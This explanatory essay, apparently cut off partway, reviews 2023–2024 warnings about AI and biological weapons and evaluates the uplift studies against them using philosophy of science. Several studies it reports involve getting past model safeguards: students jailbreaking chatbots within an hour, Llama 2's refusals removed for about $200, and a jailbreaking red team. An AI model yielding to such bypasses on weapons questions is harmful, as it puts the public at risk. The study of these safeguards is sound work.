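# Dated warnings about AI and biological weapons since 2023, and how they were revised

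## What the dispute is about and how a revised claim can be judged

Since 2023, the heads of some AI companies, biosecurity researchers and government officials have warned that AI systems could soon help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. The warnings mostly concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can answer questions about virology as well as most other subjects. A few warnings gave dates. The best known came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told the US Senate in July 2023 that the danger might be two to three years away, or between July 2025 and July 2026. Researchers have since run experiments to measure how much the models help. Some found little or no help, and others found a good deal. Meanwhile, the people who gave the warnings changed their dates, their wording and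 the standard of evidence they applied. The dispute is over whether those changes were honest responses to evidence or ways to avoid admitting that a prediction had failed.

### What the studies measure

The central term, uplift, means how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Someone with a chatbot will nearly always do better than someone with nothing, but textbooks, papers and instructional videos were online long before chatbots existed, so only a comparison with a search engine isolates what AI has added. In this literature, a novice is someone with little or no laboratory experience. Experts may also gain from AI, but there are few of them and they can already do much, whereas a tool that made novices capable would greatly increase the number of people who could do harm.

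In silico studies ask participants to answer questions or write plans on a computer, while wet-lab studies have them do physical laboratory work. The gap between the two is wide because much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Even an AI system trained on every published protocol may lack information about the equipment in a particular lab.

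A small trial shows these terms in use. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had no wet-lab experience. The task was to get harmless bacteria to make the precursor of insulin, a common procedure that took about three days. Five people could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. While preparing the trial, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speech, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 mostly fixed this problem, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without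 it.

The three-to-one result suggests uplift but could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, randomly dividing the ten people into two groups would still put three or all four finishers in the AI group about 26% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With four finishers, all four would have had to be in the AI group to meet that threshold. A study that finds no significant difference has produced a null result, which does not show that there is no difference. The Los Alamos figures are consistent both with AI tripling a novice's chances and with AI having no effect.

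A study can also produce a null result because its task is too easy or too hard. If most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to add anything, and if nobody finishes, the study can't show a difference either. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy, since people without AI mostly managed it, although an expert stepped in when volunteers got stuck, which further blurs the comparison. From all this they concluded that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead describe closely how people use the system. This is sensible advice for a small laboratory, but a study designed only to describe can't produce a result that would count against either side of a dispute.

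### Claims about ability and claims about events

A warning can make a capability claim, about what something would enable people to do, or an outcome claim, about what will happen. Suppose a builder leaves a ladder against a house. One neighbour says that anybody could now reach the upstairs window. This is a capability claim, and one could test it the same afternoon by asking ten passers-by to climb. Another neighbour predicts a burglary before Christmas. This is an outcome claim, and it also depends on whether any burglars live nearby, whether they want what is in the house, and whether somebody takes the ladder away. If there is no burglary by Christmas, the prediction was wrong, but that is little evidence against the capability claim.

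Warnings about AI and biology include claims about capability and claims about attacks, and one speaker often makes both within a few sentences. The absence of an attack is weak evidence about a capability claim. Controlled trials matter so much here because they test such a claim directly. A speaker who has alarmed an audience with talk of attacks can also use the distinction to avoid being held to either claim, by falling back on capability when no attack comes and on the possibility of attacks when a trial finds no capability.

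A claim about outcomes can also affect whether the predicted event happens. The philosopher Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, called this influence the "Oedipus effect". A warning that persuades companies to block dangerous questions may prevent the attack it predicted. The absence of an attack should not count against the person who gave the warning, but it does not confirm the warning either.

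### Popper and Albert on rescuing a theory

Karl Popper came to the problem of revised claims through a conversation with the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Popper described a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained it without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory would fail to explain, and he came to regard this as its weakness. He contrasted it with Einstein's prediction that starlight would bend as it passed the sun, which astronomers checked during an eclipse that same year. If the light had plainly not bent, that would have refuted Einstein's theory. Popper said that a good theory "forbids" certain observations, meaning that they cannot occur if it is true, and that the more it forbids, the more a successful test counts in its favour.

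A testable theory can stop being testable. According to Popper, Marx's theory of history made testable predictions that failed, and its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He wrote that a theory can always be rescued this way, but that doing so destroys or at least lowers its scientific status. Soothsayers avoid refutation by making their predictions vague from the start. Popper's remedy for both practices was to decide beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

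Decades earlier, Popper had listed ways to protect a theory from refutation in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A defender can add a hypothesis for the occasion, which in an argument about AI and biology might be a newly discovered reason why a trial could not have shown the effect. A defender can also change the definition of a key term, perhaps by shifting who counts as a novice, or question the experimenter's competence or honesty, perhaps by complaining that the trial was badly run. The last resort is to question the judgement of the theorist on the other side, perhaps by saying that the critics do not understand AI.

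Any of these replies may be correct, and Popper allowed them under certain conditions. An extra hypothesis must make the theory more testable. A new definition amounts to a new theory, which must be tested from scratch, and he ruled out "surreptitious alterations of usage" altogether. Anyone who rejects a repeatable experiment needs a counter-experiment. He exempted some harmless assumptions, such as attributing a single odd measurement that nobody can repeat to error.

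The German philosopher Hans Albert extended this outlook to social and political theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He called such escapes "immunization", and the name has stuck. It means changing a claim after evidence goes against it so that no result can count against it. Immunization closes a claim to further criticism, but Albert did not object to revision itself. *Hans Albert and Critical Rationality*, an article on his philosophy, identifies the main assumption of his theory of knowledge as the idea that everything people know stays open to criticism and revision.

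### Lakatos on when to hold on

Strictly rejecting every theory that made a failed prediction would have meant rejecting a good deal of sound science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, and that scientists often keep theories that much of the evidence contradicts. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who, like Popper, taught at the London School of Economics, built a method around this fact.

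One of his cases was Copernicus. If the earth travels round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, nobody could detect this shift. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, arguing that the stars were too distant for the instruments of the day. That must have sounded like an excuse to a sceptic in 1600, but better telescopes detected the shift in 1838.

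Another case shows why a failed prediction does not reveal which assumption was wrong. In the nineteenth century, William Prout's hypothesis required the atomic weight of every pure element to be a whole multiple of hydrogen's, but careful measurement gave chlorine a weight of 35.5. Lakatos (1968) pointed out in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that the measurement contradicted Prout only if the purified chlorine was one homogeneous substance. Natural chlorine is in fact a mixture of atoms of two weights. A laboratory trial of AI likewise tests the claim about AI together with the assumptions that the participants tried hard, that the model answered rather than refused, and that the task was neither too easy nor hopelessly hard. A disappointing result shows only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

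So Lakatos judged the whole series of versions of a theory that a group of researchers produces over time, rather than each version on its own. He called such a series a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a programme as having a hard core of central ideas, which the researchers decline to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. Good and bad programmes alike work this way. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither earlier versions nor rival theories predicted, and if some of those predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, some seven decades ahead, and it returned. A programme degenerates when its new versions only explain away failures after the event, or when their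 new predictions keep failing. Lakatos considered the emptiest revision to be a change of wording that removes a contradiction by reducing the theory's content.

For AI and biology, the hard core might be the idea that language models are lowering the level of skill a biological weapon requires. The dates, models, kinds of people and kinds of task belong to the protective belt. Suppose a trial finds that a model helps novices less than predicted. A defender might answer that the participants lacked the basic bench practice to use good advice, and that people with a month's training will gain far more from the same model. That is a new, testable prediction. If the defender says only that laboratory work is unpredictable, they have withdrawn a prediction without replacing it.

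Lakatos's standard is less useful for judging claims with deadlines. He allowed that a degenerating programme may recover, so any verdict on it is provisional. A standard that would have let astronomers wait until 1838 is unlikely to settle an argument about the next three years. A dated warning doesn't merit the same patience, because the date was part of what made it urgent. If the date passes without the predicted capability, the prediction has failed, though the broader idea may well survive, and a fair account includes both facts.

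### How far confidence should move

None of this gives a size for the change. Probability theory does, through a rule named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. (Popper would not have welcomed it here: as Lakatos notes, he rejected the idea that the better theory is the more probable one.) In its odds form the rule reads:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if the claim is false)

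Someone might give even odds (50%) to the claim that AI doubles novices' success rate in a laboratory. In this invented example, a large trial has an 80% chance of a significant result if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A significant result would multiply the odds by 80/5, or 16, raising the person's confidence to about 94%. A null result would multiply them by 20/95, or about 0.21, lowering it to about 17%.

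A smaller trial might have only a 15% chance of detecting the effect, with the chance of a false alarm still at 5%. A significant result would then raise confidence from 50% to 75%, while a null result would lower it to 47%.

The drop is small but cannot be zero. The chances of getting a result and of not getting it add up to one, so if the result is more likely when the claim is true, its absence must be less likely when the claim is true. Anyone whose confidence would rise on seeing the result must therefore lower it on not seeing it. Confidence before a trial has to equal the average of the two possible confidences afterwards, weighted by their probabilities. In the small trial, there is a 10% chance of rising to 75% and a 90% chance of falling to 47%, so the weighted average is 50%, the same as before the trial.

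A believer can therefore fairly say that a small trial with a null result shows little. But a believer who had planned to cite a positive result as support breaks the rule by saying that the null result shows nothing. The same rule applies to a sceptic who has welcomed null results and then encounters a trial that finds uplift. Honest updating means changing a claim in proportion to the evidence and leaving it open to further tests, rather than immunizing it against them.

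### Four questions to ask of a revision

1. Did the speaker announce the change before the bad result? If so, it cannot have been a reaction to that result. "Before" has to mean before the speaker could have known, since people who fund or advise a trial may hear its outcome months ahead of publication. A later change may still be sound, but then it needs better answers to the other questions.

2. Does the revised claim forbid some new result? It should be possible to name a study, with its participants, its model and roughly the size of effect, that would count against the new version. Moving a date back and altering nothing else forbids less than the old claim did until the new date arrives.

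3. Did confidence move in the right direction? Other evidence may arrive in the same months, a much stronger model for instance, and a person's overall confidence can quite properly go up in a season that also brought a null trial. The trial itself must still have taken something off, and the speaker should be able to say roughly how much.

4. Did the speaker acknowledge the change? Popper's objection to altering usage on the quiet applies to dates and standards of evidence as much as to definitions. Someone who writes that the earlier date was wrong lets readers count the miss. Someone who just gives a later date leaves them to dig up the earlier one for themselves.

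## What the 2023 warnings said and what would have counted against them

Whether Amodei later revised his claim fairly depends on what he first claimed, and he gave the Senate several versions on 25 July 2023. He testified before a Judiciary subcommittee alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. He submitted a six-page statement, read out a shorter one and then took questions. The versions differ on how likely the danger was, how soon it would come and what might prevent it.

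### The written testimony

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or imminent. Medium-term risks came from the misuse of AI for science and engineering, especially biology, and he asked the senators to focus most on these. Long-term risks, which he left undated, came from systems that might escape human control.

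In the central passage, he wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had found that the models of 2023 could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces unless "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were in force. Anthropic's own guardrails included training its models to refuse dangerous requests and building systems to catch users who broke its rules. Without such measures, he wrote, AI "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" to carry out a large-scale attack. His claim was about capability, hedged with "substantial risk" and "could" and conditional on a lack of guardrails, and it did not predict an attack.

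Other sentences in the same document are blunter. Two pages earlier, Amodei defined medium-term risks as "those we will face in two to three years", with no condition attached. This can be read as a mild claim, since people can face a risk without coming to harm, and in the next sentence he wrote only that AI "may" become good enough at science for large-scale misuse. But on the following page, after writing that AI "may" produce extraordinary insights across many sciences in that time, he wrote without qualification that this "will" greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc.

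Amodei expected so much so soon because the resources going into AI were growing fast. He estimated a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates imply roughly a sixfold to twentyfold increase each year, or thirtyfold to eight-thousandfold over two to three years. This wide range measures what goes into a model. Predicting a date for biology would also require knowing how many more of the difficult steps a model can fill in each time its power doubles, and Amodei gave no figure for that.

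### What Amodei said aloud and what the press printed

Amodei shortened the passage for his opening statement. In the record that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, he again speaks of a "substantial risk" that AI will fill in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks", but the clause about guardrails and the words "technical capability" are missing. Enabling people to attack still only means giving them the ability, but a listener could easily have heard a forecast of attacks. The transcript is rough. "Anthropic" appears as "philanthropic" more than once, and Hendrix advises readers to check quotations against the video. However, the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* has the sentence in almost identical words, so Amodei probably left the words out himself.

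Under questioning, Amodei went further than his earlier "substantial risk", telling Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, that the biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years". Near the end, when Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations, Amodei urged Congress to act fast and to "target" 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". If nothing restrained what people could do with AI, he added, "we're gonna have a really bad time". This restored the condition missing from his answer to Blumenthal, but he now allowed that the danger might arrive a year earlier. Blumenthal had already given a shorter timetable in his opening remarks, saying that a number of the witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away and that it might be less.

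Reporters shortened the claim again. Reuters quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but left out the next words, "incompletely and unreliably". The story also ran as TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). It joined the end of his next warning, about many more actors carrying out attacks, to the sentence calling this a grave threat to national security, and omitted both the "substantial risk" and the timeframe of two to three years. It did report that AI could not yet help anyone build a biological weapon. The Washington Times (2023) began with a warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" and included the hedges only several paragraphs later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with the claim that AI was "much closer than anticipated" to helping produce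 weapons of mass destruction.

Not every outlet did this. Kasperowicz (2023) wrote for Fox News, in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for such attacks, which is close to what Amodei had said. Reporters also can't be blamed for leaving out the condition about guardrails, because it was not in the statement they heard. Amodei did not quite predict biological attacks by 2026, but he helped give the impression that he had, and some people remember it that way.

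### What would have counted against the claim

The written version is the fairest to test because Amodei had time to choose his words. It combines a date, a kind of person, an ability, a probability and a condition, and different evidence is relevant to each.

At the 2023 hearing, Amodei was describing what AI systems would be able to do in two to three years, meaning between July 2025 and July 2026. If the best models of July 2026 could not fill in the missing steps, that would be strong evidence against his forecast, even if the trial showing it was published later. The lack of an attack by then would be only weak evidence. A null result from 2024 would also count for much less, because he had said that existing systems could not yet fill in those steps.

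Amodei was vague about who would gain. Reuters wrote of "otherwise unskilled" people, but his phrase was a wider "range of actors", which he did not define. It could mean people with no laboratory experience, or biology graduates who lack one rare speciality. If a study found that novices got no further with AI than with the internet, that would count against the first reading but not the second. To refute both, a study would also have to find no gain among people with some training. After a bad result for novices, a defender could truthfully say that a claim about graduates was still consistent with the testimony, but the testimony would then have ruled out less than most of its audience supposed.

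Amodei made two claims about ability. The first was that AI might supply knowledge that people could not get from a search engine or a textbook. Specialists could check this directly by putting the hardest questions to a model and grading the answers. Because he had said "all" the missing pieces, he would be wrong if the best models regularly got even one important step wrong. From this first claim he inferred that more people would have the technical capability for an attack, which follows only if missing knowledge is what holds them back. If by July 2026 a model answered every question correctly but people using it still failed in the laboratory as often as people using the internet, he would have been right about the knowledge but wrong to infer the capability from it.

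"Substantial risk" is the hardest part to score because Amodei put no number on it. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen, so its absence is only weak evidence against their forecast. Suppose a sceptic gave the capability a 5% chance of appearing, and so a 95% chance of not appearing. If it didn't appear, the odds rule from the previous section would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.2, against someone who had said 20%, and by 95/30, or about 3.2, against someone who had said 70%. "Substantial risk" is compatible with either figure, but "likely", the word he used under questioning, means more than half. The capability's failure to appear would therefore count more against his spoken claim than his written one.

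Amodei's warning also depended on the absence of appropriate guardrails. Anthropic had put some in place before the hearing, so that condition was already partly false for its own models. A public chatbot that refused to help would be no evidence against Amodei, since he had predicted trouble only if nobody took precautions. The claim concerns what a model can do with its safeguards off, which an AI company can test on its own systems but outsiders can test only on models released in full. Amodei never defined "appropriate", so if someone misused a guarded model, one could say that its guardrails hadn't been appropriate, and if nobody did, one could credit the guardrails.

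Taken together, these parts mean that a large trial would have counted against Amodei's prediction if people with some biology but no rare expertise, using one of the best models of mid-2026 without its safeguards, did no better on the difficult steps than similar people with the internet. Amodei proposed no such test. He did invite people to check in one respect, by asking Congress to fund the science of measuring what AI systems can do, and he warned that without it regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

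### The evidence behind the prediction

The evidence was a study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity specialists over the previous six months. Amodei said he was describing it "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He reported that the officials and researchers who had already been briefed all found the results "disquieting". Outsiders can learn something from that reaction, but not how strong the results were.

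Anthropic gave a little more detail in a blog post, quoted by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) in *Propaganda or Science*. Specialists had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's models. The models sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas studied, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, and could make possible some tasks that were otherwise out of reach. It thought both effects were "likely small today" but growing fairly fast, and worried that the risks "may be actualized" in two to three years rather than five or more.

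The quoted passage does include a comparison with the internet, but readers had no way to see how it was made. As 1a3orn pointed out, the passage does not say whether the specialists also spent 150 hours with a search engine. It also gives no scores for the larger and smaller models, and an extrapolation needs at least two measurements on a common scale. Anthropic may have had such measurements, but in July 2023 an outsider could only take the company's word for the trend behind the predicted date.

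The use of specialists also limits what this method can show. Amodei told Blumenthal that the key in biology had been to have world experts who concentrated on a few things. Such experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they are good at finding out whether a model contains some piece of knowledge. A novice may not know to ask. A study of this kind is therefore stronger evidence that AI can fill in missing steps than that more people will be able to use them.

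### Other warnings from 2023, with and without dates

Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had already raised similar concerns in Senate testimony on 8 March, though Matheny attached no date to them. The British government's paper on the risks of generative AI looked ahead to 2025, which came before the 2023 window closed.

The dates that Bengio gave the same subcommittee were for human-level AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) thought it might arrive within "a few years to a couple of decades", where he had earlier expected it to take between a few decades and a century. He described deliberate misuse as a possibility with existing systems, which future ones would make worse. He expected current and coming AI to let many more non-experts work with dangerous technology. Anyone could have checked the claim about existing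 systems immediately. As evidence, he cited a classroom exercise in which, as he put it, non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on how to "design pandemic-grade pathogens". The students had in fact collected published information about known viruses.

Other warnings were more tentative. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an overview that policy writers often cited, said that language models "may lower the barriers" by making existing knowledge easier to access. As 1a3orn noted, it left open how much better the models were than search engines, and called the risks largely speculative. Such a cautious, undated claim is hard to fault, but it does not support a warning about 2025 or 2026.

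### The classroom exercise at MIT

The exercise Bengio cited came from a course called Safeguarding the Future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes it. ("Dual-use" means usable for good or harm.) Three groups of three or four students and instructors, none with a technical background in the life sciences, spent one hour testing whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Each group had one computer for using GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices.

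Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that experts regard as possible pandemic threats and outlined how scientists obtain such viruses. They also directed the students to published methods and suggested ways around some of the obstacles. The chatbots refused few questions. Two groups got past the refusals with tricks they found online, and the third group met none.

Soice and colleagues concluded from this that once scientists credibly identify an agent able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including those with hardly any laboratory training. They gave no year. Their timetable depends on a scientific discovery, because they thought none of the four viruses fitted the description. Smallpox would certainly cause a pandemic if someone released it, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists and did not think the other three especially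 likely to cause one. Nothing can show the prediction to be wrong until virologists identify a virus that is both accessible and able to spread.

The exercise doesn't support that conclusion. The groups with chatbots also had search engines, and no group worked with the internet alone, so it is impossible to tell what the chatbots added. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the remark about laboratory training is unsupported. Soice and colleagues acknowledged some of this, calling it a qualitative classroom exercise and not a rigorous experiment. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. The exercise did show that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak, since students got past them within an hour.

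### The study of open model weights

Several of the same researchers then studied models that anybody can download. Once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, it can no longer control who uses the model or how they alter it. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if a future company built excellent safeguards into a very capable model and then released its weights.

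No perfectly guarded model existed, so Gopal and colleagues imitated one with Llama 2, which Meta had just released. They asked 17 participants, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists who made no secret of their intentions and tried to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Each participant spent one to three hours questioning two copies of the model side by side, and could also search the web. The ordinary copy, "Base", refused nearly all of these blatant requests, much as a perfectly guarded model would refuse subtler ones. Volunteers outside Meta had retrained the other copy, "Spicy", to answer anything. Gopal and colleagues chose the 1918 virus because most people now have some immunity from its modern descendants, and they estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would not spread today.

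Spicy nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful than Base. Nobody got enough information to obtain the virus, though one person came very close, and several learned that the project would be feasible for somebody with the right laboratory skills. Invented references and false statements wasted much of their time. The researchers themselves could get Spicy to take a user along the easiest route in about half an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Spicy therefore gave enough information only to people who already knew the answers. Anthropic's study with specialists leaves open this gap between them and people who don't.

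The firmest result is that removing Llama 2's refusals cost about $200, whereas the researchers estimate that Meta spent about $5 million training the model. The two copies allowed a real comparison on this point, and it supports the researchers' advice that no safeguard in a model will survive the release of its weights. The result also bears on Amodei's condition, because guardrails that anyone can remove for $200 can hardly be considered in place.

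The comparison did not show that Spicy was more help than a search engine, because no participants worked without a model. Gopal and colleagues replied in the paper that they had never claimed the information was otherwise unattainable. They argued that models make it easier to understand a complicated subject and to see whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by timing people with and without a model.

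Their main claim was that although current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, "future models will." They gave no date. They also concluded that "sufficiently capable" future models would help people cause pandemics unless properly safeguarded. Nothing could refute this, because any model that failed to help would count as not capable enough.

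### "Propaganda or Science" and the replies

In November 2023, 1a3orn published a sharp early criticism of this literature. The essay focused on an influential policy paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and 1a3orn checked every source the paper cited on biological risk. 1a3orn required evidence both that language models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from the internet or a textbook, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. With atomic bombs, 1a3orn argued, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

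1a3orn found almost no evidence that language models added to what people could already find on the internet. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 said the model had re-engineered some compounds that were already publicly available online, which suggested to 1a3orn, if anything, that GPT-4 added nothing. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence, "more than zero", but they rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. Sources repeatedly led back to the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, which had no comparison group using the internet alone. A study by Gopal and colleagues, published while 1a3orn was writing, also lacked such a group. The essay rewrote their defence of this omission with "Google search" in place of "LLMs", to show that the same reasoning would have justified alarm about search engines.

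It also criticised the researchers' response to an early objection. They had given Spicy extra training on virology papers, and critics asked whether any dangerous knowledge came from those papers rather than from the model. In a revised version, the researchers stated that the extra training had made no appreciable difference, but they described no experiment comparing the model with and without it, so readers could not check the claim.

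The essay's most serious charge was that none of this published research could have shown open models to be safe, an objection similar to Popper's complaint about irrefutable theories. 1a3orn noted that a single charity, Open Philanthropy, had funded many of the organisations involved, and suggested that it had either overlooked the missing control groups or got the kind of science it wanted. The essay went beyond its evidence here. One commenter, who had spent a year and a half at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, said they had never known the charity to ask for particular work. Another pointed out that it had also funded research that played down AI's part in biological risk.

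Many of the replies under *Propaganda or Science* said that nobody serious was claiming the models of 2023 were dangerous, and that the concern was about later ones. The policy paper said in a footnote that it made no predictions about how risky the next generation would be, but 1a3orn found another passage saying it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose some extreme risks. Critics had nothing definite to test, because the paper asked governments to prepare for the next generation while declining to make predictions about it.

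A Gopal study co-author, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that a group with only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, arguing that people can use a language model as a cheap expert and ask it anything. The co-author then challenged sceptics to bet that such models would have roughly no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years, and asked why weapons should be different if they wouldn't take the bet.

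A sceptic could decline the bet and still object that a tool may be useful in a laboratory without supplying whatever a would-be attacker lacks. 1a3orn expected language models to speed up laboratory work for everyone, as spreadsheets do, and thought this would probably be good on balance. A reader with a degree in molecular biology thought that practical skill was the real barrier, and that a person able to follow a model's complicated instructions could find the same information elsewhere. The co-author replied that, as a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, they had mostly asked senior students which procedure to use for a given purpose, and that a model could now answer such questions. If that's right, some of what people call tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody has bothered to explain to beginners.

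1a3orn's strong rejoinder was that questions like these are innocent, and the guarded chatbots that companies run themselves will answer them too. So guardrails against questions about weapons matter less the more the danger comes from ordinary laboratory help. This also affects Amodei's prediction, because he had made the danger depend on the absence of guardrails.

They also disagreed about secrecy. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation to which several of the researchers belonged, said that people in the field base their views partly on information that would be dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that this makes mistakes harder to catch, because someone who has misread a secret example will never hear the correction. 1a3orn accepted that such secrets exist, but thought that anyone who uses them to argue for laws must be especially open about everything else, and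 should say what evidence would count against the claim.

The co-author hoped that more rigorous studies from RAND and others would make the risks, "or lack thereof", clearer within months. RAND had already announced a trial that would include teams with only the internet, and 1a3orn objected to its design before it had any results. The rules barred every team from using printed material, including textbooks, while a language model had probably learned from many textbooks. This would bias the trial in favour of AI, so 1a3orn could have used the objection to discount a finding that AI helped, but not a finding of no effect.

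## The first controlled studies in 2024 and how each side read them

RAND published its trial in the last week of January 2024, and OpenAI published a larger one within days. Both trials randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, which provided the comparison that critics had found missing from the 2023 studies. AI companies have since replaced the models involved several times, and neither result is much evidence about the systems of 2026. The trials are still useful for seeing how people on each side treated evidence once they had it.

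### RAND's red-team study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) described a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of an adversary. Twelve three-person teams each wrote a plan for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two each also had one of two language models, identified only as A and B. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member, and was meant to include a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models.

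Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest score for each plan, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biology and security scores and took the square root, which penalises plans that are much weaker in one area than the other. A plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2, compared with 3 under a simple average.

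Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The twelve published scores imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.25 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams. The closest result to uplift was that teams with model A scored 0.88 points higher on security than the internet teams. That difference was not statistically significant either, and the chat logs did not show that it came from the model.

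Every plan, with or without AI, scored below the scale's satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues thought this might be because such an attack is hard to plan, but they also thought their volunteers might have been poor stand-ins for real attackers.

Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios, and in their results who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all fifteen. This suggests that the models of 2023 could not make up for a lack of biological knowledge, though no similar team worked without a model. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer questions it is trained to refuse, and it got the highest score, 5.24. However, it joined late, only four experts judged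 its plan, and it missed the final round of scoring, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers read its chat logs and concluded that it had done well by reading academic papers carefully and had hardly needed the model.

The models' refusals also affected the result. Model A declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Model B refused less often, but users had to check its answers, and one team called them "inconsistent at best". Mouton and colleagues tested only models with guardrails, whereas Amodei's written warning in 2023 was about what AI could do without appropriate guardrails.

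The report concludes that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. It also draws a weaker conclusion, that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The results from twelve teams support the weaker conclusion. The chat logs add some evidence beyond that, because the researchers read them all and found no critical information that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage.

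### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI ran a larger study, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts given GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, which they used at a secure site after handing in their phones. The students given GPT-4 had the ordinary version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals.

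Each person worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody would learn the whole process for any one agent. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. One of its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and another checked the grades.

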